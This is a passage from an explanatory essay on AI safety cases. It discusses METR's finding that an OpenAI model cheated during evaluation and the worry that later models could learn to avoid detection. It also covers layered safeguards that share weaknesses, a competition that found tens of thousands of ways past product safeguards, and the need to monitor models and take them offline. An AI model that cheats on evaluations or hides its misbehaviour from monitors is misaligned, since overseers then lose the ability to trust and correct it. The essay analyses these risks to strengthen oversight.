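METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected bad behaviour and told METR about it. This suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. In terms of the Bayesian example, METR treated the incidents as evidence of a high detection rate. But catching obvious misbehaviour is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch careful misbehaviour. METR accepted this, writing that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because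 they might have learned to avoid detection.

The evaluation took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions but warned the public not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

### Is proof the wrong standard?

Engineers switch on a nuclear reactor without first proving that it can never fail. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says a safety case must make a compelling argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The operator has to keep the case up to date until the system is retired. By this standard, no test should be expected to rule out a capability completely.

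A developer can also rely on safeguards other than the model's weaknesses. Refusals might stop most attackers, monitoring might catch some of the others, and the difficulty of buying restricted materials might stop most of those who remain. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a case of this kind and finds that many objections that would defeat an inability argument on its own matter less when other safeguards provide much of the protection. It even finds a strong argument for dropping the inability argument altogether.

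The null findings alone could not have justified the launch. But OpenAI already had refusals and monitoring in 2023, so judging the launch fairly means asking whether the testing and safeguards together were good enough.

However, several layers can share a weakness. If refusals and monitoring each fail to stop 30 per cent of attackers, and the two fail independently, 9 per cent get past both. If the trick that defeats the refusals also hides the request from the monitoring, 30 per cent do. Safeguards therefore need testing as much as capabilities do. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a recent competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

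Monitoring also has to lead to action in time. Goemans and colleagues include it in their template because nobody can write a test for a kind of cyberattack that doesn't exist yet. They ask developers for evidence that they will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and be able to take the model offline in an emergency. They say this could fail because the harm could happen before anyone responds, or because a company has strong financial reasons not to withdraw its product.

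In some areas, developers have already had to stop arguing that their models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI relies on safeguards to reduce the danger. The card places the models below "High" only for AI self-improvement.

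How strong a null finding a developer needs therefore depends on what else could stop an attacker. A remaining 11 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability might be tolerable if the developer has tested its safeguards well and can switch the model off. It would be much harder to accept for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can neither rely on safeguards nor switch the model off.
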